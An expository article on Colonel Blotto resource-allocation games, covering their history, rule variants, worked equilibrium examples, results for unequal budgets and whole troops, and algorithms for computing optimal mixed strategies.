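# Colonel Blotto games as a test of learned strategies

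## The rules of the game and why no fixed plan is safe

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget of troops among several battlefields. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The player who sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, regardless of the margin. The military setting is mostly incidental. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) cites work that applies the same model to politics, network security and marketing, where parties, hackers or firms spread limited resources over many small contests.

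How well a plan does in this game depends entirely on the opponent's plan. A player whose plan the opponent can foresee will usually lose, so good play has to be random. This is also why researchers use the game to test strategies learned by people, trained agents and language models. The results are easy to misread, because a player can beat a particular set of opponents without being hard to beat in general, and neither result shows that the player reasons well about its opponents.

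### Origin

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, describes Borel's example as defending three points against an aggressor with equal forces. Kaźmierowski credits the first solution, for three battlefields and equal budgets, to a 1938 book by Borel and his colleague Jean Ville, but Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit it to Borel's 1921 note. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, solved the game for any number of equally valuable battlefields when budgets are equal, and for two battlefields with any budgets.

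The colonel's name is older than that memorandum, which often gets the credit for it. *Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein and Shoham, 1989) traced the name to *The Week-End Problems Book* (1933) by H. Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban". In his puzzle, Colonel Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, which three enemy units hold in an unknown arrangement. By 1949 the statistician John Tukey could assume his readers knew of the colonel.

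### One name, several games

An allocation is a complete division of a player's troops among the battlefields. For example, (2,2,1) puts two troops on the first battlefield, two on the second and one on the third. The classic rules make players use all their troops, and unused troops would be worth nothing anyway. Kaźmierowski studies a variant in which raising or sending troops lowers a player's payoff, so holding some back can be better.

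Beyond these shared rules, games called Colonel Blotto differ a good deal, and a result about one version need not hold for another. Troops may come in whole units, which gives a finite list of allocations, or be continuously divisible, which gives a continuum. Most of the early exact solutions are for divisible troops, and Kaźmierowski notes that nobody has a general description of the equilibria for whole units.

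Budgets may be equal or unequal. Grometstein and Shoham illustrate the unequal case with armies of four and three units fighting over four mountain passes. In their sample play, the larger army takes two passes, the smaller takes one, and neither takes the last. If troops are divisible and there are n battlefields, a player with more than n times the opponent's budget can put more troops on every battlefield than the opponent has in total, and so has no need to hide the plan.

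Battlefields may also differ in value, and the two players may value the same battlefield differently, as in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015). When the players' values differ, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

The rule for tied battlefields can change the result of a game. In Borel's rules, as Kaźmierowski gives them, a tied battlefield counts for neither side. Paarporn and Marden award every tie to the same player, and Young gives each side an equal chance of winning a tied battlefield. Paarporn and Marden say their choice makes little difference to the main results for divisible troops, but ties are common when each side has only a few whole troops. When (2,2,1) meets (2,3,0), for example, each side wins one battlefield and they tie on the first. Borel's rule makes that a draw, while a rule that favours one player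 gives that player the win.

The choice of scoring rule has the largest consequences. Under count scoring, the payoff is the number of battlefields won, or their total value, and authors often write it as battlefields won minus battlefields lost. Under majority scoring, the payoff depends only on who wins more battlefields. Either rule could be called the original. Kaźmierowski gives Borel's payoff as won minus lost, while Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, describes the classic game as an attempt to defeat the opponent on two battlefields out of three. Young explains that both can be right because, with three equal battlefields and equal budgets, neither player can win all three. Apart from ties, every result is then two to one, so the two objectives are equivalent.

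With five battlefields, count scoring and majority scoring can rate the same allocations differently. If an opponent with 100 troops sends 20 to each battlefield, the allocation (24,24,24,24,4) wins by four battlefields to one, and (34,33,33,0,0) wins by three to two. Count scoring rates the first reply well above the second because it wins by a margin of three rather than one. Majority scoring rates them equally, so a player loses nothing by giving up two battlefields from the start. Elections work like majority scoring. *OR Forum—Blotto Politics* (Washburn, 2013) models the United States Electoral College as a majority game with unequal values, in which the party that spends the most in a state, after adjusting for any head start, takes all its electoral votes.

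### Counting the allocations

If m troops must be divided in whole numbers among n battlefields, each allocation can be written as a row of m dots for the troops and n−1 bars for the borders between battlefields. For example, (2,2,1) becomes ••|••|•. Each row corresponds to exactly one allocation, so there are as many allocations as ways to choose which n−1 of the m+n−1 places hold the bars. That number is C(m+n−1, n−1).

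| Troops | Battlefields | Allocations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 66 |
| 100 | 5 | 4,598,126 |
| 100 | 9 | about 352 billion |

A payoff table has a row for each of one player's allocations and a column for each of the other's. The table for the smallest of these games has 441 entries, few enough to fill in by hand, but the table for 100 troops on five battlefields has about 21 trillion.

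### Five troops on three battlefields

The smallest game in the table shows most of what makes Blotto difficult. Each player must place all five of their troops across three battlefields, in whole numbers. The player who wins more battlefields scores +1 and the other scores −1. A tied battlefield counts for neither player, and if both win the same number, both score 0. The 21 possible allocations come in five shapes, with three orderings of (5,0,0), six of (4,1,0), six of (3,2,0), three of (3,1,1) and three of (2,2,1).

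An even spread such as (2,2,1) looks prudent, since it leaves nothing undefended. It loses to (3,0,2), which in turn loses to (0,1,4).

| Match | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0,2) against (2,2,1) | 3 beats 2 | 0 loses to 2 | 2 beats 1 | (3,0,2) |
| (0,1,4) against (3,0,2) | 0 loses to 3 | 1 beats 0 | 4 beats 2 | (0,1,4) |
| (2,2,1) against (0,1,4) | 2 beats 0 | 2 beats 1 | 1 loses to 4 | (2,2,1) |

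The last row completes a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A game with such loops is called nontransitive, and which of the three allocations is strongest depends on what they are played against.

All three winners follow the same method. They send no troops to the battlefield where the opponent is strongest, and one more than the opponent to each of the other two. Any troops left over can go anywhere. Math with Bad Drawings (2026) calls this "win small, lose big" and compares it to a devious line-up in a school tennis match, in which a team sacrifices its weakest player in the top position so that every teammate meets an easier opponent.

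The recipe always works in the five-troop game. With five troops on three battlefields, the opponent's strongest battlefield holds at least two troops, leaving at most three on the other two battlefields combined. Beating the opponent on both of those takes one extra troop on each, so at most five in all, which is the number available. The recipe wins both battlefields outright, so it works under any tie rule. Every one of the 21 allocations therefore loses to some other allocation.

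This argument depends on the numbers, and some versions of the game do have a safe fixed plan. With three troops each on three battlefields, (1,1,1) never loses, because beating it on two battlefields would take four troops. On two equally valuable battlefields with equal budgets, every allocation draws with every other, because whoever has more troops on one has fewer on the other. Gross and Wagner found a less trivial case with three battlefields of different value, divisible troops and equal budgets. If one battlefield is worth at least as much as the other two together, each player can safely send everything to it. An opponent who does the same gets a draw, and one who sends troops elsewhere loses that battlefield and can win only the other two, which together are worth no more.

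Restricting the allocations can have the same effect. In one parlour version, each player writes three positive whole numbers in non-decreasing order with a fixed total, and the player who is higher in two of the three places wins. If the total is 12, (2,4,6) cannot lose. To beat it in the first two places, a list needs at least 3 and 5, so its third number must also be at least 5, which brings the total to at least 13. Winning either of the other two pairs also takes at least 13. The order rule prevents the opponent from putting a low number wherever it would help most.

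### Random play and equilibrium

The five-troop game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The same strategies are best in games whose two payoffs always add up to some other fixed number, such as the total value of the battlefields. A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. Against (2,2,1), the allocations (3,0,2) and (0,3,2) are both best responses.

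A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. No pair of fixed allocations can be an equilibrium here. Every allocation loses to some other allocation, so the best response to a fixed allocation scores +1. In such an equilibrium both players would score +1, which is impossible because their payoffs must sum to zero.

The way out is to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, and in this context game theorists call a single allocation a pure strategy. If u(x,y) is the first player's payoff when allocation x meets allocation y, and the players draw x and y independently from mixed strategies p and q, the first player's expected payoff is

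U(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) u(x,y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of allocations.

Randomness alone does not make a player safe. Suppose someone plays (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4) with probability one third each, as one would play rock, paper and scissors. Each of the three scores zero on average against this mixture, but (1,2,2) draws with the first two and beats the third, for an average of one third of a point per game. So does (3,2,0). Of the 18 allocations outside the mixture, four beat it on average, six break even and eight lose to it. Testing the mixture only against its own three members would miss this weakness, and the same problem can arise whenever someone tests a strategy only on the opponents at hand.

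An equilibrium strategy has to withstand every possible allocation. Paarporn and Marden write the condition as a pair of inequalities. The mixed strategies p\* and q\* form an equilibrium if, for every alternative p and q,

U(p,q\*) ≤ U(p\*,q\*) ≤ U(p\*,q).

The left-hand inequality means that the first player cannot gain by moving away from p\*, and the right-hand one means that the second player cannot lower the first player's payoff by moving away from q\*. The number in the middle is the value of the game, which is the same at every equilibrium. When both players have the same budget and the rules treat them alike, as in the five-troop game, the value is zero. In that game, a player can guarantee this value by shuffling 3, 2 and 0 into a random order.

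John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. His minimax theorem shows that the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to. Ville (2009), in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, written in 1955, quotes von Neumann's remark that from 1921 on Borel had suspected the theorem was false or possibly false. Ville came to the subject when Borel asked him to write up his Sorbonne lectures on games of chance, and he found a simpler proof that also covered continuous sets of strategies.

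Divisible troops can still leave a game without an equilibrium, because a payoff can jump when one side sends slightly more than the other. Young gives an example with two lobbyists who have equal budgets and bid for three voters. The first lobbyist needs voter 1 and at least one of the others, and the second wants the measure to fail. Both want to spend nearly all of their budget on voter 1, but not all of it, and however close a bidder gets to the full budget, there is reason to get closer. Young proved that this game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. If money came in whole coins, the list of bids would be finite and von Neumann's theorem would apply again.

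For large games, researchers usually settle for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a stated small amount by switching. On the scale from −1 to +1, a tolerance of 0.01 means that switching would gain a player at most as much as turning one loss in a hundred games into a draw.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a result against the worst-case opponent, but it may not get the best result against the actual one. Ville made this point about chess in his lectures at the Institut Henri Poincaré. He observed that the minimax theorem gives a perfect player a way to play against another perfect player, but not a way to take full advantage of an imperfect one.

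## What equilibrium play looks like

The safe strategy in the five-troop game is to assign 3, 2 and 0 troops to the three battlefields in random order, with each of the six orderings equally likely. This treats the battlefields alike, so its average payoff doesn't depend on the order of the opponent's troops. Checking one ordering of each way the opponent can split five troops is therefore enough to confirm that the average is never below zero.

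| Opponent's allocation | Orderings that win | Orderings that draw | Orderings that lose | Average score of the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,1) | 2 | 4 | 0 | +1/3 |
| (5,0,0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | +1/3 |
| (3,1,1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (4,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3,2,0) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The shuffle plays the six orderings of (3,2,0) with equal probability. Against (2,2,1), the orderings (3,0,2) and (0,3,2) each win two battlefields, while the other four win one, lose one and tie one. Against (4,1,0), the two orderings with nothing on the first battlefield win, the two with nothing on the second lose, and the other two draw. Only the most even split, (2,2,1), and the most concentrated, (5,0,0), lose to the shuffle on average, in any order. No allocation averages more than zero against it, so no mixture of allocations does either. If both players shuffle, neither can gain by changing strategy,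 so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Looking at one battlefield at a time gives the same answer. The shuffle sends 0, 2 or 3 troops to any battlefield, each with probability 1/3. An opponent can therefore calculate the expected payoff from sending each number of troops there, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

| Troops sent by the opponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's average result on that battlefield | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | +2/3 | +1 |

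The allocation (2,2,1) is worth 0 + 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and (3,1,1) is worth 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. These sums use count scoring, which adds the results from each battlefield. In this game, count scoring gives the same result as majority scoring, even when some battlefields are tied.

### Each battlefield as an auction

When troops are divisible, there are infinitely many allocations, so nobody can check them one by one. Under count scoring, though, the expected number of battlefields a player wins is still the sum of the chances of winning each one, which is enough to work out how many troops to send to a single battlefield.

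Suppose each player has B troops and there are n equally valuable battlefields. Let F(x) be the chance that the opponent sends fewer than x troops to a particular battlefield, and so the chance that x troops win it. If an extra troop raised this chance more in one place than in another, a player could gain by moving troops there. An equilibrium strategy leaves no such opportunity, so each extra troop must add the same amount to the chance of winning. The graph of F is therefore a straight line, so the number of troops sent to each battlefield is uniformly distributed. The range starts at zero because the smallest amount anyone sends almost never wins, and any troops sent there would be wasted. The average must be B/n, which is the midpoint of the range, so the range ends at 2B/n.

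With 100 troops and five battlefields, the number sent to each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 40. Against this strategy, x troops win a battlefield with probability x/40, and any troops beyond 40 are wasted. An opponent with 100 troops therefore wins 100/40 = 2.5 battlefields on average, however the troops are divided, provided that no battlefield gets more than 40.

The whole-number game roughly follows this pattern. With five troops and three battlefields, the average is 1⅔ troops per battlefield, and twice that is 3⅓. The shuffle never puts more than three troops on any one battlefield, which is just under that limit.

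Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, compare each battlefield to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. Unused troops are worth nothing in the classic game, but troops sent to one battlefield are unavailable for the others, so sending them is like paying a bid. In the example, each battlefield is like a prize worth 40 troops. A bid of x troops wins it with probability x/40, so the expected winnings equal the bid.

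Players need to randomise because whoever sends more troops to a battlefield always wins it. Kovenock and Roberson contrast this rule with the one in a game that Friedman solved in 1958, where a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of the troops there. In that game, both players can use a fixed plan, dividing their troops in proportion to the battlefields' values.

### Making the numbers add up

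A player needs a joint distribution, a rule for drawing all five numbers together, that gives the right distribution on each battlefield and always adds up to 100. If the player instead drew a number between 0 and 40 for each battlefield independently, the total would average 100 but have a standard deviation of about 26. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, call finding such a joint distribution the main challenge in studying the game's equilibria. They avoid it by using strategies whose distributions on individual battlefields are only approximately right, and they prove that the resulting error becomes negligible when there are many battlefields.

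For three equal battlefields and equal budgets, the exact answer in Borel and Ville's book is now known as the disk solution. Gross and Wagner describe it geometrically:

1. Draw an equilateral triangle and let each side stand for a battlefield.
2. Draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and put a hemisphere on top of it.
3. Pick a point at random from the surface of the hemisphere, with equal areas equally likely.
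4. Drop the point straight down onto the triangle, and divide the troops in proportion to its distances from the three sides.

The budget balances because the three distances add up to the height of the triangle. Each distance is also uniformly distributed because parallel slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, a result that goes back to Archimedes. The distance from a side ranges from zero to the circle's diameter, which is two thirds of the triangle's height. Each battlefield thus receives between zero and two thirds of the troops, as the auction argument requires.

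Most of the resulting allocations are quite uneven. A hemisphere is steep near its rim, so much of its surface lies above the outer part of the circle. Only about 13% of draws land within half a radius of the centre, which represents an equal split.

Gross and Wagner extended the method to n equal battlefields by replacing the triangle with a regular n-sided polygon. For three battlefields of different value, they used a triangle with sides proportional to the values and divided the troops in proportion to the areas of the three smaller triangles formed by joining the point to the corners. Each battlefield's average share of the troops then equals its share of the total value. When one battlefield is worth at least as much as the other two together, the sides can't form a triangle and the construction doesn't apply, but sending all the troops to that battlefield is safe.

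### Unequal budgets

When one player has more troops, the weaker player has to leave some battlefields empty. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved this case for three or more equal battlefields, divisible troops and count scoring. Write S for the stronger player's budget and W for the weaker player's. The main part of his theorem applies when W/S is greater than 2/n and at most 1. A pair of strategies is then an equilibrium if and only if both players stay within their budgets and meet these conditions on every battlefield:

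- The stronger player's number of troops is uniform between 0 and 2S/n.
- The weaker player sends nothing with probability 1 − W/S, and otherwise sends a number that is uniform over the same range.

The weaker player wins nW/(2S) battlefields on average, and the stronger player wins the rest.

If one player has 100 troops and the other has 60 on five battlefields, the ratio is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.4. The stronger player sends between 0 and 40 troops to each battlefield. The weaker player leaves each battlefield empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise sends 20 troops on average. Its overall average is therefore 0.6 × 20 = 12 troops per battlefield, which uses all 60. Each of those troops wins 1/40 of a battlefield on average, so the weaker player can expect to win 1.5 battlefields and the stronger player 3.5.

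The weaker player leaves some battlefields empty so that it can compete over the full range on the others, which Kovenock and Roberson liken to guerrilla warfare. If it instead sent between 0 and 24 troops to each battlefield, uniformly, the stronger player could send 24 to four of them and win all four, with four troops left over for the fifth. The stronger player would then win about 4.2 battlefields on average instead of 3.5. In equilibrium, the stronger player always sends troops to every battlefield.

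Below the threshold, for ratios from 1/(n−1) to 2/n, the weaker player leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − 2/n, and otherwise sends an amount uniform between zero and its entire budget. Roberson (2010) corrected his statement of this result in *Errata*. With 30 troops against 100 on five battlefields, the weaker player contests two battlefields on average. In the equilibrium Roberson gives, the stronger player sends exactly 30 troops to each battlefield with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends an amount uniform between zero and 30. The tie rule matters here because the weaker player could tie by sending all 30 troops to one battlefield. Vu (2020), in *Models and Solutions of Strategic Resource Allocation Problems*, notes that Roberson awards ties to the stronger player.

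| Weaker player's troops, against 100 on five battlefields | Chance of leaving a given battlefield empty | Battlefields the weaker player wins on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 60 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.67 |

The correction also shows that, for the more unequal budgets, Roberson's argument that the single-battlefield distributions are unique works only for the weaker player, although the expected payoffs are still unique. According to Kovenock and Roberson, the main theorem extends to battlefields of different values if there are at least three of each value. Their 2015 paper shows that if the two players also disagree about the values, even the payoffs may differ between equilibria.

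### Whole troops and the General Lotto game

When troops can't be divided, making the allocations add up to the budget is again difficult, and whether the total is odd or even complicates this further. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, avoided part of the difficulty by first solving an easier game called General Lotto. In this game, each player chooses a probability distribution over the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a fixed average. Each player then draws one number, and the higher number wins. Only the average is fixed, so a player with an average of 2 may sometimes draw 4, or even 40.

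*Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) explains how General Lotto helps with Blotto. When the battlefields are equally valuable, a player loses nothing by shuffling an allocation at random, so the search can begin with shuffled strategies. Only the frequency of each troop number then matters. These frequencies form a General Lotto strategy whose average is the budget divided by the number of battlefields. Every Blotto strategy corresponds to a General Lotto strategy in this way, but some General Lotto strategies have no matching Blotto strategy. If actual allocations can reproduce an optimal General Lotto strategy for each player, those allocations are also optimal in Blotto, because an opponent has fewer possible replies there.

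Suppose each player has six troops for three battlefields, an average of two. One optimal General Lotto strategy draws 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Against it, sending t troops to a battlefield gives an average result of (t − 2)/3 for any t up to 5, so no distribution with an average of two can come out ahead. A Blotto player can carry out this strategy by shuffling 0, 2 and 4 across the battlefields, since they add up to six. Drawing 1 or 3 with equal probability is also optimal in General Lotto, but no set of Blotto allocations can reproduce it, because three odd numbers never add up to six. With nine troops, the player can carry out the odd-numbered strategy by shuffling 1, 3 and 5, but can't carry out the even-numbered one.

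Hart used this method to find optimal strategies for every whole-troop game with equal budgets and equal battlefields. With unequal budgets the method covers only some cases, and Dziubiński added others by restricting the General Lotto game to account for odd budgets. With divisible troops, the stronger player's average result per battlefield, counting wins as +1 and losses as −1, is 1 − W/S when Roberson's main theorem applies. For ten troops against eight on three battlefields, this is 0.2, but Dziubiński's formulas for whole troops give about 0.185, because ten troops don't divide evenly among three battlefields. For ten against seven, the result rises slightly with whole troops, from 0.3 to about 0.306, because the weaker player would like to send only even numbers and an odd budget forces at least one odd number into every allocation.

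Dziubiński's formulas still don't cover some games, including the small game of seven troops against five on three battlefields. A computer can solve a game of that size directly, so only a general formula is missing.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) points out that the main results of Roberson and Hart assume the two players' payoffs have a constant sum even when battlefields are tied. Scoring wins minus losses satisfies this assumption, but counting only battlefields won and giving tied ones to neither player does not, because each tie lowers the combined score.

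### Many optimal strategies

Even when theory fixes how often a player should send each number of troops to each battlefield, the player can combine those numbers into allocations in many ways. In the five-troop game, playing only (3,2,0), (2,0,3) and (0,3,2), with probability 1/3 each, sends 0, 2 or 3 troops to every battlefield equally often, just as mixing equally over all six orderings of (3,2,0) does. The two mixtures therefore get the same average score against any given allocation. The three allocations beat one another in a loop, as (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4) do, but no allocation outside the loop can exploit this mixture.

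Gross and Wagner showed that, with three equal battlefields and divisible troops, an optimal strategy can avoid almost all possible allocations. Besides the hemisphere, they describe an optimal strategy that draws allocations from a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with more weight towards its edges. The player can replace that hexagon with six smaller ones, choose one with a die roll, and draw from it in the same way. This cuts the area in use by a third, and repeating the step produces ever finer "snowflakes". Weinstein later found an optimal strategy that uses only allocations along a one-dimensional path.

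Gross and Wagner believed that every solution for three equal battlefields has uniform single-battlefield distributions, but could not prove it. Roberson's theorem confirms this for divisible troops, but it does not always hold for whole troops. In the five-troop game, a player can toss a coin to choose between (3,2,0) and (3,1,1), then shuffle the chosen allocation across the battlefields. This mixture also averages at least zero against every allocation, yet it sends one troop to a given battlefield a third of the time, which the plain shuffle of (3,2,0) never does. It gains more than the plain shuffle against (5,0,0), 2/3 instead of 1/3, but only breaks even against (2,2,1), where the plain shuffle gains on average. Two optimal strategies can therefore differ in how much they gain from particular mistakes.

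When a zero-sum game has many equilibria, a player can choose any optimal strategy without guessing which one the opponent has chosen. This is because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Kaźmierowski notes that mixtures of optimal strategies are also optimal.

This freedom makes equilibrium play hard to recognise from data. Under count scoring, a mixed strategy is optimal if it keeps to the budget and has the right distribution on every battlefield. But troop counts pooled from many games don't show that anyone is playing such a strategy. If a third of a population always choose (3,2,0), a third always choose (2,0,3) and a third always choose (0,3,2), the pooled counts match the equilibrium. A stranger who meets a random member can't gain an advantage, but anyone who has met that member before can win every time. A single player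 who uses the three allocations in strict rotation also produces the equilibrium counts while being predictable. To test for equilibrium play, a researcher also has to look at complete allocations and at whether earlier choices predict later ones.

### What changes under majority scoring

Nearly all the results above are for count scoring, but many studies of learned play use majority scoring. The two rules are equivalent for three equal battlefields and equal budgets, so the disk solution is optimal under both.

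Unequal budgets break this link, since the stronger player may win all three battlefields and only count scoring rewards the third win. Kovenock and Roberson report that Weinstein found bounds on the equilibrium payoffs for majority scoring with unequal budgets, whereas Roberson's theorem gives a full description for count scoring.

With more battlefields, the link between count scoring and majority scoring no longer holds even when budgets are equal, because majority scoring depends on which battlefields a player tends to win together. Gross and Wagner's triangle provides an example with five equal battlefields and 100 troops per player. A player draws an allocation for three imaginary battlefields worth 2, 2 and 1, splits the first amount equally between battlefields 1 and 2, splits the second equally between battlefields 3 and 4, and sends the third to battlefield 5. Every battlefield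 receives a uniform amount between 0 and 40, and the total is always 100, so the strategy is optimal under count scoring.

The opponent replies with (30,30,40,0,0). The 40 troops always win battlefield 3. Battlefields 1 and 2 hold equal numbers of enemy troops, so the opponent wins both with probability 3/4 and otherwise loses both. Under majority scoring, the reply therefore wins 75% of games, by three battlefields to two, and loses the other 25% by four to one. Under count scoring it only breaks even, because it averages 2.5 battlefields. Changing at random which battlefields are paired helps the first player, but the same reply still wins at least 55% of the time under majority scoring.

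A strategy for a five-battlefield majority game can therefore match the uniform distributions exactly and still be easy to exploit, and a learned strategy that departs from them isn't necessarily flawed.

Unequal battlefield values also change equilibrium play. Laslier (2005), in *Party Objectives in the “Divide a Dollar” Electoral Competition*, compared the two kinds of scoring for parties that promise money to three groups of voters, any two of which form a majority. All voters can expect equal treatment when parties maximise their expected votes, but voters in small groups do better when parties maximise their chance of winning. Suppose the groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the electorate. A party that only wants to win has no reason to value the largest group above the smallest, because any two groups are enough. If each group gets a third of the money on average, a member of the smallest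 group can expect more than twice as much as a member of the largest.

In equilibrium, a large battlefield can also receive a greater share of the troops than its share of the total value. *Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (2013) shows this for games with one large battlefield and several small ones, in which a player needs either the large one and any small one, or all the small ones. Under majority scoring, the number of troops a battlefield should get depends on how often winning it would decide the game, so its value is a poor guide.

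In 2010 Kovenock and Roberson described equilibrium under majority scoring as largely an open question. If troops can't be divided, an equilibrium always exists, and researchers can search for it by computer. In *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, for instance, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński extend Hart's shuffling idea to games whose payoff isn't proportional to the number of battlefields won. If troops can be divided, an equilibrium may not exist, as Young showed with his two lobbyists.

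## Computing an equilibrium

A computed equilibrium gives the value of the game, which doesn't depend on the opponents chosen for a test. Researchers can therefore use it to find weaknesses that a test against particular opponents would miss. A learned strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of that value against its worst possible opponent. Exact formulas cover only some versions of the game, so for most others a computer has to find the equilibrium.

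### The full linear program

For a zero-sum game, the standard method is a linear program, which maximises one quantity subject to conditions that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probability p(x) of each allocation x and the guaranteed payoff V:

maximise V, subject to
Σ p(x) u(x,y) ≥ V for every opposing allocation y,
Σ p(x) = 1, and p(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

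Each inequality in the second line requires the mixed strategy to have an average payoff of at least V against one opposing allocation. Mixed replies need no separate inequalities, because the payoff against a mixed reply is an average of the payoffs against the allocations in it. In the game with five troops on three battlefields, the program has 21 probabilities and 21 inequalities, and the best V is zero. A second program of the same kind finds the opponent's strategy.

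This method works for count scoring, majority scoring and any tie rule, since only the entries of the payoff table change. However, the linear program grows quickly. With 100 troops on five battlefields, it has about 4.6 million probabilities and as many inequalities. If the battlefields are equally valuable, players lose nothing by shuffling their troop numbers among the battlefields at random, so the program needs only one probability per shape, meaning a set of troop numbers regardless of order. The payoff table for the 46,262 shapes still has about two billion entries, and adding battlefields soon makes this version too large as well.

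### One battlefield at a time

Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, found the first method whose running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of troops and battlefields. They replaced the probabilities of whole allocations with the probability p_i(s) that a player sends s troops to battlefield i. With 100 troops on five battlefields, this takes 505 numbers. If q_i(t) is the same thing for the opponent, the expected payoff is

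U = Σ p_i(s) q_i(t) u_i(s,t),

where the sum runs over all battlefields i and troop numbers s and t. The payoff u_i(s,t) on each battlefield can be anything, provided that one player's gain is the other's loss. The method therefore covers unequal values, any tie rule and head starts. It requires the total payoff to be a sum over battlefields, so it doesn't cover majority scoring, even though the paper's abstract describes the aim of the game as winning a majority.

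Some sets of probabilities, however, don't belong to any real strategy, just as some General Lotto strategies have no matching Blotto strategy. Ruling out all such cases takes an exponential number of conditions. Ahmadinejad and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region known to contain the solution and repeatedly cuts part of it away. The method requires only a routine that can find a violated condition whenever there is one, rather than the full list of conditions.

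That routine reduces to finding the allocation with the highest total score, given a score for each number of troops on each battlefield. Dynamic programming does this by adding one battlefield at a time. Suppose the opponent in the five-troop game places 3, 2 and 0 troops on the battlefields in random order. The table gives the best average result from each number of troops, counting a battlefield won as +1 and one lost as −1.

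| Troops available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result on one battlefield | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | +2/3 | +1 | +1 |
| Best total on two battlefields | −4/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Best total on three battlefields | | | | | | 0 |

To fill an entry in the second row, the routine tries every number of troops on the new battlefield and looks up the best result for the remaining troops in the row above. The last row is filled the same way, and its single entry shows that no allocation can average more than zero against the shuffle. With 100 troops on five battlefields, this calculation takes fewer than 26,000 additions, so finding a best response is easy even when listing every allocation is hard.

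The last step turns the solution back into a strategy that someone can play. A classic result in optimisation guarantees that a mixture of at most 506 allocations can reproduce all 505 probabilities. The same dynamic programming routine helps to find those allocations.

This method runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. Later papers give two different estimates of its running time, and the lower one grows as the twelfth power of the number of troops and the fourth power of the number of battlefields. For 100 troops on five battlefields, that is more than 10²⁶ steps.

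### Allocations as paths

*Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) made the calculation practical by adding variables, which removes the need for most of the conditions. Its method uses a graph with a starting point followed by one layer of points for each battlefield. Each point represents the total number of troops sent so far, and an allocation is a path through the layers. For example, the allocation (2,2,1) is the path 0 → 2 → 4 → 5.

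A mixed strategy corresponds to one unit of flow through this graph, divided among the paths according to their probabilities. The flow is valid if none of it is negative and the amount entering each intermediate point equals the amount leaving it. These conditions are enough because any valid flow can be split back into paths. To recover a strategy, the program picks a path that carries flow, removes as much as that path can carry, and repeats until no flow is left.

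The opponent's best response is also a path through the opponent's own graph, the one with the highest total payoff. The same linear program can therefore include the dynamic programming calculation as a set of inequalities. With N troops and K battlefields, the program has on the order of N²K variables and constraints. Behnezhad and colleagues also proved that no linear program that works for every game of this kind can have substantially fewer constraints.

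They ran the program on a computer with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory.

| Battlefields | Troops per player | Allocations per player | Constraints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 million | 3,595 | 3.6 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 212 million | 7,320 | 31 seconds |
| 15 | 30 | 115 billion | 10,265 | 2 min 21 s |
| 20 | 30 | 19 trillion | 13,210 | 9 min 13 s |

The constraint counts leave out the non-negativity constraints. The computed values were close to those in Roberson's solution for divisible troops, especially with many troops per battlefield. The method has the same scope as that of Ahmadinejad and colleagues, and it extends to players with several kinds of resources, such as money and staff. The program then grows quickly. With two kinds of resources, its size depends on the fourth power of N instead of the second.

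### Learning an equilibrium by repeated play

Another approach is to let two simulated players play each other many times and learn from the results. A player's regret is how much better the best single allocation would have done than the player did over all the rounds so far. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

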